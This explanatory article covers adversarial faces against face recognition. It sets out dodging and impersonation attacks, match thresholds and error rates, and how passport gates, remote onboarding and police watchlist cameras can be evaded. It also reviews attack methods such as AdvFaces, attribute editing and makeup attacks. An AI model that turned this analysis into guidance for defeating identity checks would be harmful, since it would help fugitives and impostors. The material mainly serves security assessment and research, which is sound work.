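# Natural-looking adversarial faces and the security of automated identity checks

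## How automated face checks decide and where an altered face can enter

An adversarial face is a face image, or a real face altered with makeup, accessories or light, that someone has optimised to make face recognition software decide wrongly. Such software compares faces to establish or confirm who a person is. It is used to unlock phones, check travellers at passport gates, verify bank customers who open accounts from home, and help police look for wanted people in crowds. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network could misclassify a picture after a change too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) surveys the attacks on face recognition that followed.

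A natural-looking adversarial face can have visible changes, such as makeup or a new beard, as long as people still take it for an ordinary, unmanipulated face. How much danger it poses to a given check depends partly on the software and partly on whether anyone looks at the face and what they compare it with.

### From photograph to decision

Every check needs a reference image. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of unlocking a phone. During enrolment, the owner photographs his or her face from many angles, and the phone stores a mathematical representation of it called a template. Each later attempt to unlock the phone produces a new template, which the phone compares with the stored one. In modern face recognition, the template is an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a recognition model computes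 from a face image. The list is usually scaled so that, as a vector, it has length one.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the steps between the camera and the comparison. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition model that Google researchers published in 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Some systems also even out pose and lighting, for instance by generating a frontal view of a turned head. After these steps, the recognition model, a neural network, computes the embedding.

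Training arranges the embeddings so that photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction and photographs of different people point in different directions. Two widely used models, ArcFace and CosFace, do this with a training objective that pushes different people apart by an angle. The usual similarity score is therefore the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

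For embeddings of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The score ranges from −1 to 1. If it reaches the match threshold, the system classifies the two images as showing the same person.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose Anna's enrolled record is (1, 0) and the match threshold is 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. Anna and Ben both come to the door, and Ben claims to be Anna.

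| Face at the camera | Embedding (rounded) | Score against Anna's record | Angle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 37° | Accept |
| Ben, unaltered | (0.47, 0.88) | 0.47 | 62° | Reject |
| Ben, altered | (0.53, 0.85) | 0.53 | 58° | Accept |

Anna's score is 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.80, a genuine match. The system correctly rejects Ben at 0.47. An alteration that turns his embedding by four degrees raises his score to 0.53, which is above the threshold, and the final comparison can't distinguish this from a 0.53 that Anna might score in poor light. Such a small turn is enough because Ben's original score was already close to the threshold. Anna would have to turn her embedding by more than 23 degrees to avoid being recognised.

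Similarity thresholds in real systems can be surprisingly low. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) used a cosine threshold of 0.28 for ArcFace, the value at which the model wrongly accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test set of web photographs. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, which already indicates a resemblance because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions lie close to 90 degrees apart.

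### Two errors, and what a longer list does to them

NIST measures a system by running millions of comparisons on real images and separating the scores for same-person pairs from those for different-person pairs. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold score for a match makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. For a phone, NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100,000 might be a good balance.

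Both rates describe people who present themselves honestly, and NIST measures deliberate attacks separately. A false match rate of one in 10,000 is therefore not an estimate of how often an altered Ben gets in, only a minimum. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker can skip the alteration and hope for one of the system's ordinary mistakes. This matters more when attackers have several faces to try. If a camera misses each listed person 5% of the time, independently, then a group of twenty who need only one member to get past it will succeed about 64% of the time without altering anyone's face.

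A comparison of one face with one claimed identity, as at a passport gate, is verification. A watchlist search compares a face with every entry on a list of wanted people. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat the watchlist as the general case and verification as a watchlist with a single entry. The search has its own pair of errors: an alert for someone who is not on the list, and silence for someone who is. Where the false match rate does not vary between demographic groups, a NIST derivation gives the expected number of false alerts per search as the length of the list times the false match rate:

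FPIR = N × FMR

where FPIR stands for false positive identification rate, N for the number of entries and FMR for the false match rate. With 10,000 entries and a false match rate of one in a million, one passer-by in a hundred triggers a false alert. The volume of scans then turns a small rate into a heavy workload. Police cameras in London made 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026, which led to 44 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). At one false alert per hundred scans, that many scans would produce 17,000 of them. To bring the number down to 17 with the same invented list, the police would need a false match rate of one in a billion.

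### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

In a dodging attack, which many papers call obfuscation, the attacker tries to keep the system from recognising them. In an impersonation attack, the aim is to make the system take the attacker, or an image, for a chosen other person. Both are optimisation problems over the altered face *x′*. Dodging minimises the similarity score s(f(x′), f(r)) and impersonation maximises s(f(x′), f(t)), where *f* is the recognition model, *r* is the attacker's own record and *t* is the target's. Dodging succeeds when its score falls below the system's match threshold, and impersonation succeeds when its score rises above it.

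Each search also has a constraint on *x′*, a rule about which alterations the attacker may use, and this rule differs between kinds of adversarial face. In the classical formulation, which Vakhshiteh and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the smallest total change in pixel values that alters the decision. A rule that allows only makeup, or only a change of apparent age, leads to a quite different set of images.

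Dodging is generally easier than impersonation because any wrong answer will do. The two-entry example doesn't show this, because an arrow on a flat page can turn only left or right. In hundreds of dimensions, a dodger can turn the arrow in almost any direction, while an impersonator has to turn it towards one particular person's arrow.

An altered face can enter in front of the camera, after the image is captured, or in the enrolled record. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack physical if it changes the scene before the camera captures it, and digital if it changes the pixels afterwards. Physical attackers cannot adjust every pixel of the picture, including the background, and a printer or camera would spoil such fine changes, so they use stickers, hats, makeup or light on and around the face. Deb and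 colleagues describe an attack on the record, in which a person on a border watchlist gets an altered photograph into the database so that his ordinary face later matches a harmless identity. The scenario assumes that the agency accepts a picture he controls, which only some agencies do.

An attacker with white-box access can inspect the target model's inner workings and calculate which small change to the image shifts the score most. Attackers on deployed systems rarely have this access. With black-box access, they can at most submit images and see the results, and Deb and colleagues note that most commercial products allow only a few queries at a time. Attackers therefore usually optimise the face against a surrogate, a similar model that they can inspect, and hope that the face transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target.

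An attack that nearly always fools one face recognition model can nearly always fail against another. In Deb and colleagues' experiments, images made with a standard step-by-step method, projected gradient descent, dodged FaceNet in 99.70% of comparisons but one of two commercial products in only 1.49%. Their own method uses a single recognition model to train an image generator, and then needs no access to the target. It dodged the same commercial product in 60.71% of comparisons and achieved impersonation in about 20%. The products date from 2019 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the finding that attacks can transfer poorly between models is more durable.

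### Three properties that papers run together

Researchers describe adversarial faces as imperceptible, realistic or identity-preserving, often in the same paragraph and as if each term implied the others. Kilany and Mahfouz define both dodging and impersonation as adding a perturbation that the human eye cannot perceive. Vakhshiteh and colleagues also allow visible changes, provided that the image looks natural. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and what it must look like depends on the situation.

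Invisibility, naturalness and identity preservation each require a different test with a human viewer. To test whether a change is invisible, the tester shows the original and altered images and asks the viewer to find a difference. For naturalness, the tester shows only the altered image and asks whether it looks like an ordinary face or photograph. For identity preservation, the tester shows both images and asks whether they show the same person, however many differences the viewer notices.

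An invisible change keeps whatever qualities the starting image had. A natural-looking portrait still looks natural and still shows the same person, which probably explains why authors treat invisibility, naturalness and preserved identity as one property. Invisibility occurs alone only when the starting picture is bad. For example, if a face is so coarsely pixelated that it looks like a damaged file and nobody could recognise it, nobody will notice small changes to a few grey values, but the picture will look no more natural than before and had no recognisable identity to preserve.

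A good prosthetic disguise looks natural to a stranger, but friends would not recognize the wearer, and the change is obvious beside a photograph of the wearer without it.

Conspicuous face patterns are the reverse case, because nobody would think them ordinary but a colleague would presumably still recognise the wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested optimised patterns on the faces of 20 people of varied ethnic background, though only against software. The patterns moved the typical similarity score well towards the threshold but did not always push it across. Several participants reported that they could not unlock their own phones with Face ID.

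The measured size of a pixel change does not reliably show how noticeable it is to people. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice but which counts as a large change in most images. Pictures at the same numerical distance from an original can also look almost identical to it or grossly distorted.

### What five settings demand of the attacker

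Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an invisible change, and found no compelling case. An invisible change can help an attacker by delaying discovery and making denial easier, but a cruder method usually works as well. The face checks below don't require an attacker to make invisible changes either, because only someone who has both the original and the altered picture can notice that they differ, and hardly anyone in these settings has both.

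Identity is more complicated because a person at a checkpoint compares the face with a record, which may show someone else. Deb and colleagues present an impersonation image that looks like the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo but that ArcFace matches to the actor Brad Pitt. The image preserves Ronaldo's identity very well, which is a drawback for an impostor if an officer compares it with Pitt's photograph. The table therefore separates identity preservation (still looking like oneself) from likeness to the person on record.

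| Setting | Who controls the image | Does a person look? | What that person compares | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or door access | Attacker: the live face. Owner or operator: the record | Nobody at a phone; perhaps a guard at a door | Often nothing; a careful guard compares the visitor with the matched record | At a phone, none of the three properties. Before a guard, a natural look, plus likeness to the record if the guard compares |
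| Passport gate | Traveller: the live face. Issuing state: the photograph in the chip | Officers watch the queue and the screens; another officer takes referrals | After a referral, the traveller with the passport | A natural look; after a referral, likeness to the passport photograph |
| Remote onboarding | Applicant: the face, the phone and potentially the data it sends | Depends on the provider | The selfie with the portrait on the identity document | None of the three if software decides alone; otherwise a natural look and likeness to the portrait |
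| Passport application | Applicant, where the agency accepts a submitted photograph | Usually a caseworker, and border officers for years afterwards | The photograph with earlier ones or with the applicant; later, with the traveller | A natural look and identity preservation |
| Watchlist camera | Passer-by: the live face. Police: the camera and the list | Officers nearby; one of them checks each alert | The camera image with the list entry, but only after an alert | A natural look |

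In the simplest case, a thief with a stolen phone can hold up anything to the camera, so Gilmer and colleagues class the attack as one without constraints on the input. At a door with a guard, they expect a rational attacker to choose a high-quality prosthetic over eyeglass frames that fool only the software, because the guard may have instructions to check the matched record against the visitor. They also describe a group of banned people trying to enter a guarded area. The guards do not know the banned faces and look only for covered faces and suspicious behaviour, so any disguise that leaves a mostly uncovered, real-looking face will work.

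Frontex, the European Union's border agency, forbids unsupervised passport gates in its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*. The gate compares a live image with the one in the passport chip, and a traveller who fails goes to manual control. British gates also check government watchlists and test for attempts to trick the camera, according to *An inspection of ePassport gates* by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Avoiding a match at a gate doesn't help an attacker, because a non-match leads to an officer. Impersonation is the useful attack, but it works only if the software accepts the face at the first attempt.

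*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) describes three roles for British border officers: a roving officer watches the queue, a monitoring officer supervises the gates on screens, and a referrals officer questions people the gates reject. Border Force's procedure recommends 30 minutes at the screens and sets a limit of one hour. At all three airports that inspectors visited in May 2023, officers said they regularly exceeded the hour, and at Stansted inspectors saw shifts of an hour and three quarters. The inspectors did not see any referrals officer use the face recognition equipment meant for catching impostors, though Neal adds that many referrals came from faulty Home Office data and not from a face mismatch. Three short visits cannot establish a national pattern, but they suggest that an attacker at a gate often needs to look natural only to a tired officer watching several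 screens.

In remote onboarding the applicant holds the camera, so they can insert a false image behind the lens (an injection attack) as well as present one in front of it (a presentation attack). This allows digital alteration in a way that an airport check does not. Whether the altered face must also look right to a person depends on the provider's procedure, which an assessor has to check for each service.

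In a passport application, the applicant alters the reference photograph instead of the face presented at the check, and can later arrive at the border with an unaltered face. The photograph has to pass inspection by a caseworker and then by every officer who compares it with the traveller. Identity preservation matters more here than in the other four settings. A morph, which blends two people into one image that both can match, has to preserve both identities.

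A watchlist camera system favours the dodger because an officer checks a face only after the software has flagged it. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines an alert as a notification that follows a similarity score above the threshold, and the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that an officer then compares the two images and decides whether they match. If the score stays below the threshold, no officer makes that comparison. The guide also mentions that there will be plenty of police around the camera, so a painted face would draw attention, while a changed but ordinary appearance would not. In a retrospective search, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software lists the most similar faces from a national database and an operator verifies the matches. The operator may still pick out a person whose score has dropped,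 provided that the face remains recognisable and is still on the list.

These arrangements can change while the recognition model stays the same. *About Face*, a commentary from the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA), describes a British proposal to stop comparing travellers at gates with their passport photographs. Gates would instead use the picture stored with the traveller's electronic travel authorisation or visa, or, for British citizens, with their passport application. For foreign visitors, the gate would compare the traveller with the application photograph and rely on an earlier electronic comparison of that photograph with the passport. The gate might look the same to the officer at the screens, but its security would depend more on what happened when the applicant submitted the picture.

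## Fixing what counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is the share of altered images that lead to the wrong decision the attacker wants. The operator can change that share by moving the match threshold, without changing the model or the images. A higher threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so readers can't interpret the rate unless the tester states the threshold.

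Suppose Ben makes five altered photographs of himself, hoping to pass as Anna. The software compares each photograph with Anna's record and with his own. The scores in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Score against Anna's record | Score against Ben's record | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | Matches Ben | Matches Ben |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.46 | Matches both | Matches neither |
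| 3 | 0.41 | 0.38 | Matches both | Matches neither |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.33 | Matches both | Matches neither |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.18 | Matches Anna | Matches Anna |

Four of the five photographs score at least 0.30 against Anna's record, but only one scores at least 0.50, so raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 cuts Ben's success rate at impersonation from 80% to 20%. Against his own record, one photograph scores below 0.30 and four score below 0.50, so the same change raises his success rate at dodging from 20% to 80%.

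The operator of a passport gate worries mostly about impersonation and can raise the threshold, though this sends more honest travellers to an officer. At a watchlist camera the main attack is dodging, which calls for a lower threshold. But a low threshold would give police who scan crowds against long lists too many false alerts, so they have good reason to set a high one, even though it helps a wanted person with an altered face.

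### Thresholds in attack papers and in practice

Raw thresholds are not comparable between models, because each model spreads its scores differently. They can be compared by false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that a model wrongly matches. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that edits portraits with an image generator. They tested it on four recognition models, setting each threshold to give a false match rate of one in 100. The thresholds ranged from 0.167 for IR152 to 0.409 for FaceNet, so a score of 0.30 would be a match on IR152 but not on FaceNet.

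A false match rate of one in 100 is lenient compared with the rates required of real checks. *Flux-Guard* applies it to its own attack and to eight earlier ones, though Deb and colleagues used one in 1,000 for ArcFace. Frontex's technical guidelines for passport gates require one in 1,000 or less, and the gate should wrongly reject no more than 5% of honest attempts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets a false match rate of one in 2,000 for faces, with false non-matches below 1%, for the Entry/Exit System, which records the border crossings of short-stay visitors from outside the European Union. A draft revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines tightened the required rate for logging in to online services from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels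 evolve in NIST guidance*.

NIST's current tests of face recognition software use even stricter settings. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by a vendor that takes part, lists a false match rate of one in a million for comparing visa photographs with border photographs, and one in 100,000 for comparing border photographs with pictures from unattended kiosks. NIST uses these settings to rank algorithms, not to advise operators.

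| Setting | False match rate | False non-match rate | Times stricter than *Flux-Guard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flux-Guard* experiments | 1 in 100 | — | 1 |
| Frontex, passport gates | 1 in 1,000 or less | 5% at most | 10 or more |
| European Commission, Entry/Exit System | 1 in 2,000 | below 1% | 20 |
| NIST draft, online login | 1 in 10,000 | — | 100 |
| NIST test, border against kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 13.17% (median) | 1,000 |
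| NIST test, visa against border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.78% (median) | 10,000 |

An operator with poor cameras may have to relax the threshold to keep the queue moving. In NIST's test, the median algorithm wrongly rejects fewer than one honest person in a hundred with visa and border photographs, but about one in eight with kiosk pictures, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches. A tester should therefore use the operator's actual threshold and report the false non-match rate beside the attack rate, because a system that rejects nearly everyone will also have a low attack rate.

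Amazon gives its advice on another scale, the similarity score used by its face recognition service, Rekognition. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a threshold of 99% where accurate matches are important, for instance in law enforcement. The advice has not always been consistent. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson tells police to use at least 95%, while an Amazon manager recommends 99% in a blog post. A 99% threshold does not mean that 99% of the matches are right. To find the false match rate at either threshold, an assessor would have to run pairs of photos known to show different people through the service. The higher threshold protects people from false accusations, but it also makes dodging easier.

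*Flux-Guard*'s average success rate of 86.5% on celebrity portraits, measured at a false match rate of one in 100, is an upper limit for the same images and models at a stricter threshold. How far the rate would fall depends on how many scores lie just above the original threshold. Readers can work out the drop only if researchers publish the scores or count successes at several thresholds. *Flux-Guard* reports only average confidence scores for two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, and an average doesn't show how many images would pass a given threshold. An average of 70 could come from a hundred images at 70, or from fifty at 95 and fifty at 45. At a threshold of 80, none of the images would succeed in the first case and half would in the second.

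### Unaltered faces as a control group

Some faces match the wrong person without any alteration, so a tester has to run the unaltered photographs as well. *Flux-Guard* includes this control for 1,000 celebrity portraits, split into four groups with one target person each. On the MobileFace model, 23.1% of the unaltered portraits already matched their target. The average over the four models tested was 10.4%, about ten times the false match rate that the thresholds were supposed to give.

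A threshold that gives one false match in 100 on one collection of faces may give a quite different rate on another. With only four targets, one who resembles many of the portraits can also raise the total considerably. On a second collection of 332 images, the average for unaltered faces was only 2.77%.

The control makes some attacks look much weaker. In the same experiment, projected gradient descent reached 43.9% on MobileFace, but unaltered portraits alone reached more than half that rate. On FaceNet it reached 1.85%, against 1.60% for the unaltered portraits, so it had practically no effect. *Flux-Guard*'s own attack reached 99.5% on MobileFace and 62.9% on FaceNet, far above the control on both.

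A fairer measure counts only the faces that the system rejected before the alteration. Let *c* be the success rate of the unaltered images and *a* the rate after the attack. If every image that matched before still matches afterwards, the success rate among the others is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

For projected gradient descent on MobileFace, this gives (0.439 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or about 27%. Researchers who keep the result for each image can count this share directly, without the assumption.

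Tests of edited faces need a second control. *Flux-Guard* adds glasses or lipstick, or changes hair colour, while it optimises the image. Glasses alone might change the score, so to isolate the effect of the optimisation, a tester also needs portraits with the same glasses and no attack. For dodging, the control should be a new, unaltered photograph of the same person, because pose and lighting also cause non-matches.

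### Joint success against software and people

When a person also checks the face, an attack has to get past both the software and the person. The joint success rate is the share of images that get past both. Depending on the setting, the person may judge whether the face looks natural, whether it resembles the record, or both.

Two separate success rates only set limits on the joint rate. Suppose that 85 of 100 images fool the software and 60 of the 100 pass with people. Then 15 images fail with the software and 40 fail with people. If no image fails both tests, 55 images fail somewhere and 45 succeed at both. If the 15 are all among the 40, then 60 succeed at both. The joint rate lies between 45% and 60%. In general, if *m* is the success rate against the machine, *h* the rate against humans and *J* the joint rate, then

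max(0, m + h − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(m, h)

With lower rates, the limits can be too wide to be useful. If 50% of the images fool the software and 40% pass with people, the share that does both could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

Multiplying the two rates, which gives 51% in the first example, is correct only if success with the software is independent of success with people. The two are probably related, because a stronger alteration usually moves the score further and looks odder. When *Flux-Guard* put more weight on visual quality, the pictures improved and the attack success rate fell. It compared settings, not individual images, but the result suggests that the joint rate may often be closer to the lower limit.

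To measure the joint rate, researchers have to show people the same images that the software scored and record both results for each image. They also have to decide in advance how many viewers must accept an image for it to pass. *Flux-Guard* gives no joint rate because no people judged its images. It measures quality with formulas, and one of them, the Fréchet inception distance, produces a single number for a whole collection, so it can't show which images look natural.

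### Attempts and people

An attacker at a gate usually gets more than one chance. In the process that Frontex describes, the gate keeps taking and comparing pictures until one matches or the time runs out. Each capture and each comparison should take no more than a second. The European Commission, by contrast, defines the false match rate for a single attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

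1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would give the attacker a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because they all compare the same face with the same record, so the true figure is probably between 20% and 67%.

Dodging is harder when a camera takes several pictures of a passer-by. If one match is enough for an alert, he has to stay below the threshold in every picture. A system that misses him in 80% of single pictures will miss him in five independent pictures in a row only 33% of the time.

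A success rate for images also doesn't show how the successes are spread across people. Suppose ten attackers make ten images each, and 50 of the 100 images match. If every attacker has five matching images, all ten can get in by submitting one of them. If five attackers have ten matching images each and the others have none, only five can get in. For judging risk, the share of attackers who succeed within the permitted attempts matters more than the share of images that match. The number of targets matters too. *Flux-Guard*'s 1,000 portraits impersonate only four people, so they provide little evidence about how easily someone could pass as a fifth.

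Small tests cannot show that a breach is very rare. To measure a false match rate of one in 1,000, Frontex recommends at least 30,000 comparisons between different people, which should produce about 30 false matches. If a tester tries 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

A passport gate might count as breached if someone using another person's passport, whom the gate rejects with an unaltered face, gets through with an altered one in a single visit. The gate must be running at its normal threshold, and no officer may stop the person. A watchlist camera might count as breached if a listed person whom the system normally flags walks past without triggering an alert or attracting an officer's attention.

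### Dodging as a breach and as protection

For the operator of a watchlist camera, a successful dodge is a breach because the system exists to find the people on the list. If the police are looking for a man and the camera misses him, his motive makes no difference. Anyone can use a published tool, and the software cannot distinguish a fugitive from a citizen who dislikes surveillance, since both produce a low score.

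Researchers often present the same techniques as protection from unwanted recognition. In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) treat the social network as the adversary. Their program alters a user's photographs before upload so that the platform cannot recognise the face. They argue that a platform that recognises faces can work out where its users go, what they do and whom they meet, and that government agencies may later use labelled photographs that others have scraped from it. Blurring the face would also prevent recognition, but it would remove much of the reason for sharing the picture.

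This use also changes the human test, because people who share an altered picture have to be content with it themselves, whereas someone trying to evade a camera has to look ordinary to strangers. In surveys with 423 participants, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who cared more about privacy would tolerate stronger alterations.

The two sides are partly thinking of different situations. The case for protection from face recognition is strong for someone who posts holiday photographs, because he has not presented himself for an identity check. It is weak at a border, where the state is entitled to know who is entering. Police cameras are a harder case because they also scan people who are on no list and who may object to being scanned. An assessor can record every listed person the system misses as a breach of its purpose without deciding whether the police should be using the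 camera.

However, papers on protection don't always measure dodging. *Flux-Guard* offers its attack as a privacy tool, but the attack works by impersonation, pushing the user's portrait towards one of the four target people. Its verification test counts the portrait as a success if it matches the target, even if it also matches the user, as Ben's photographs 2, 3 and 4 do at a threshold of 0.30. A match with the user hardly matters to an impostor, but it means the portrait fails to protect someone who wants to stay unrecognised.

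*Flux-Guard*'s search test is more informative about privacy. It compared 500 altered portraits with 504 enrolled faces, including the user's own and the four targets. On average over the four models, the target ranked first, ahead of the user, in 58.5% of searches, while the attack succeeded in 86.5% of verification tests. The target was among the first five in 86.0% of searches, but the user may still have ranked higher in some of those. Before treating a "protection rate" as a dodging rate, an assessor has to check whether the researchers compared the altered portrait with the user's own record.

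## How semantic constraints make an attack look natural

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threshold and on which images the attacker may use. Let A(x) be the set of allowed images when the starting photograph is *x*. Dodging minimises s(f(x′), f(r)) over all x′ in A(x), and impersonation maximises s(f(x′), f(t)) over the same set, where *r* is again the attacker's own record and *t* is the target's. If A(x) contained every possible image, impersonation would be trivial, because the attacker could submit a photograph of the target.

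A semantic constraint limits A(x) to changes that people can name, such as makeup, age, pose or expression. Some attacks set a hard limit that the search cannot cross. Others attach a penalty to visible change, so that a dodging attack minimises

s(f(x′), f(r)) + λ d(x′, x)

where *d* measures the visible difference and λ sets how much it counts. A penalty guarantees nothing about any particular image, because a conspicuous change can still pay off if it lowers the score far enough.

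### Small changes to every pixel

The oldest constraint sets a limit ε on the change to each pixel:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

This rules out glasses, a beard or a turned head, all of which change some pixels strongly. But the attacker can still move every pixel up or down separately, and thousands of tiny changes add up. If gᵢ is the effect on the score of one grey level at pixel *i*, the largest possible shift is about

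ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

A black-and-white picture measuring 112 by 112 has 12,544 pixels, each with a grey level between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing a typical pixel by one level shifts the score by 0.00001. Changing every pixel by two levels, each in whichever direction raises the score, would then raise it by about 0.25, taking Ben from 0.47 to 0.72 against Anna's record.

The resulting pattern depends on what the recognition model is sensitive to and has little to do with the shape of the face. It is invisible when weak but looks like grain when strong. Deb and colleagues measured how much the images changed using structural similarity, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. When they used projected gradient descent for dodging, the altered faces scored only 0.29 on average. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method,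 scored 0.25, though they had raised its limit on pixel changes eightfold to make it more effective.

Later noise attacks also leave visible flaws. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, describe ghosting and unnatural skin texture in images from TIP-IM, a noise attack from 2021. They were comparing TIP-IM with their own attack, so they had an interest in finding flaws in it.

### Why a large change can look ordinary

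Lipstick changes few pixels, but it changes them a lot. Suppose that the lips cover 400 pixels of the same picture and that lipstick darkens each by 50 levels. The usual measure of total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes:

- Two levels at every pixel: 2 × √12,544 = 224
- Lipstick: 50 × √400 = 1,000

By this measure, the lipstick is more than four times as large as the faint pattern, and its strongest pixel change is 25 times as large. Random changes of about nine levels at every pixel would give the same total as the lipstick and would probably make the image look like a noisy photograph.

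Lipstick added by an attack looks ordinary because its pixel changes all go in the same direction and stop at the edge of the lips, where people expect the colour to change. Someone who sees only the altered picture can compare it only with other faces, and many people wear lipstick. A semantic edit can therefore change the pixels a great deal and still look natural, as long as the result is a plausible face.

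However, the plausible face may be somebody else's, and the attacks below differ widely in how they try to preserve identity.

### A mask learned by a generative network

AdvFaces, the 2019 attack by Deb and colleagues, came between pixel noise and semantic editing. It still adds a pattern to the photograph, but a neural network learns what the pattern should look like. For a face *x*, a generator *G* produces a mask G(x), and the altered face is

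x′ = x + G(x)

The generator's training loss has three terms. The first rewards lowering the altered face's similarity to the attacker's own photograph or raising its similarity to a target. The second penalises large masks, using max(ε, |G(x)|), where |G(x)| is the total size of the mask. This penalty is constant below ε, so shrinking the mask further does not reduce it. The third comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered faces from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. Together the two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

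The size penalty confines most of the change to the eyebrows, eyes and nose. The discriminator discourages patterns that look out of place there. When Deb and colleagues removed it, visible artefacts appeared. When they used all three terms, the structural similarity of the dodging images averaged 0.95.

The realism made impersonation less successful. On FaceNet, the only model used to guide training, AdvFaces achieved impersonation in 20.85% of comparisons, compared with 76.79% for projected gradient descent. Impersonation also needed a larger mask than dodging, and Deb and colleagues acknowledge that an impersonation image may contain features of both the attacker and the target. For dodging, AdvFaces reached 99.67% on FaceNet and 97.22% on SphereFace, which was not used in training, but it did much worse on the commercial product mentioned earlier.

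The constraint still allows small changes that no one could name. It requires only that they go undetected by a particular discriminator, which may not detect the same changes as a person would.

### Edits of named attributes

An attacker can instead start from a list of attributes, such as glasses, hair colour or a smile. SemanticAdv, an attack from 2020, changes one attribute at a time until an image succeeds or the list runs out. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) argue that this wastes effort because the attribute that matters most differs from face to face. Their attack, SAA-StarGAN, ranks the attributes before it uses them.

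It relies on StarGAN, a network that redraws a portrait with a chosen attribute added or removed. For each attribute *a*, the attack makes an edited portrait xₐ and calculates

Sₐ = cos(f(x), f(xₐ))

The attribute with the lowest similarity has moved the embedding furthest. If glasses gave 0.70 and a smile 0.93, for instance, the attack would use glasses. It then takes StarGAN's internal features from two layers, blends them and turns the blend back into a picture. It adjusts the weights of the blend, searching for a version of the edit that produces the wrong decision.

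When FaceNet guided the attack, all the impersonation images succeeded on FaceNet at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The success rate on nine other models was between 31.5% and 54.3%. The 80.5% success rate in the abstract comes from a single pairing, in which ArcFace guided the attack and the images were tested on a model with a closely related architecture.

Restricting an attack to a list of attributes rules out arbitrary pixel patterns, at least in principle, but still allows very large changes. CelebA, the dataset on which Khedr and colleagues trained StarGAN, labels 40 attributes. Their simpler comparison method picks attributes at random from a set that includes gender, youth and pale skin. A portrait with the gender changed may look natural but no longer show the same person, and the attribute's name doesn't indicate whether friends would still recognise the face.

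Attacks that changed two facial attributes usually succeeded slightly less often than attacks that changed one, and when Khedr and colleagues changed more than two, some results looked unrealistic. A version of the attack that uses only the target system's scores rejects images that differ too much from the original, but it still produced a few unrealistic faces. Khedr and colleagues measured image quality with formulas, as the AdvFaces researchers did.

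Other attribute attacks do not control each feature separately. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Adv-Attribute (2022) as a search for editing directions inside a GAN. This gives the attacker more freedom than switching glasses on or off, because a direction can combine several features in any proportion.

### Makeup copied from another picture

Makeup attacks limit the change to places where people wear cosmetics. Adv-Makeup (2021) draws realistic eye shadow around the eyes. AMT-GAN (2022) copies a whole style of makeup from a reference photograph. Both leave the pose, the background and the bone structure of the face unchanged, but allow strong colour and texture on the skin, such as lipstick.

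According to Wang and colleagues, AMT-GAN optimises the copied makeup together with adversarial noise. Viewers can attribute the visible changes to ordinary makeup, but the noise may also affect the software. In their tests, at a false match rate of one in 100, AMT-GAN achieved impersonation in 44.8% of attempts on celebrity portraits and 60.8% on LADN, a smaller collection with varied makeup.

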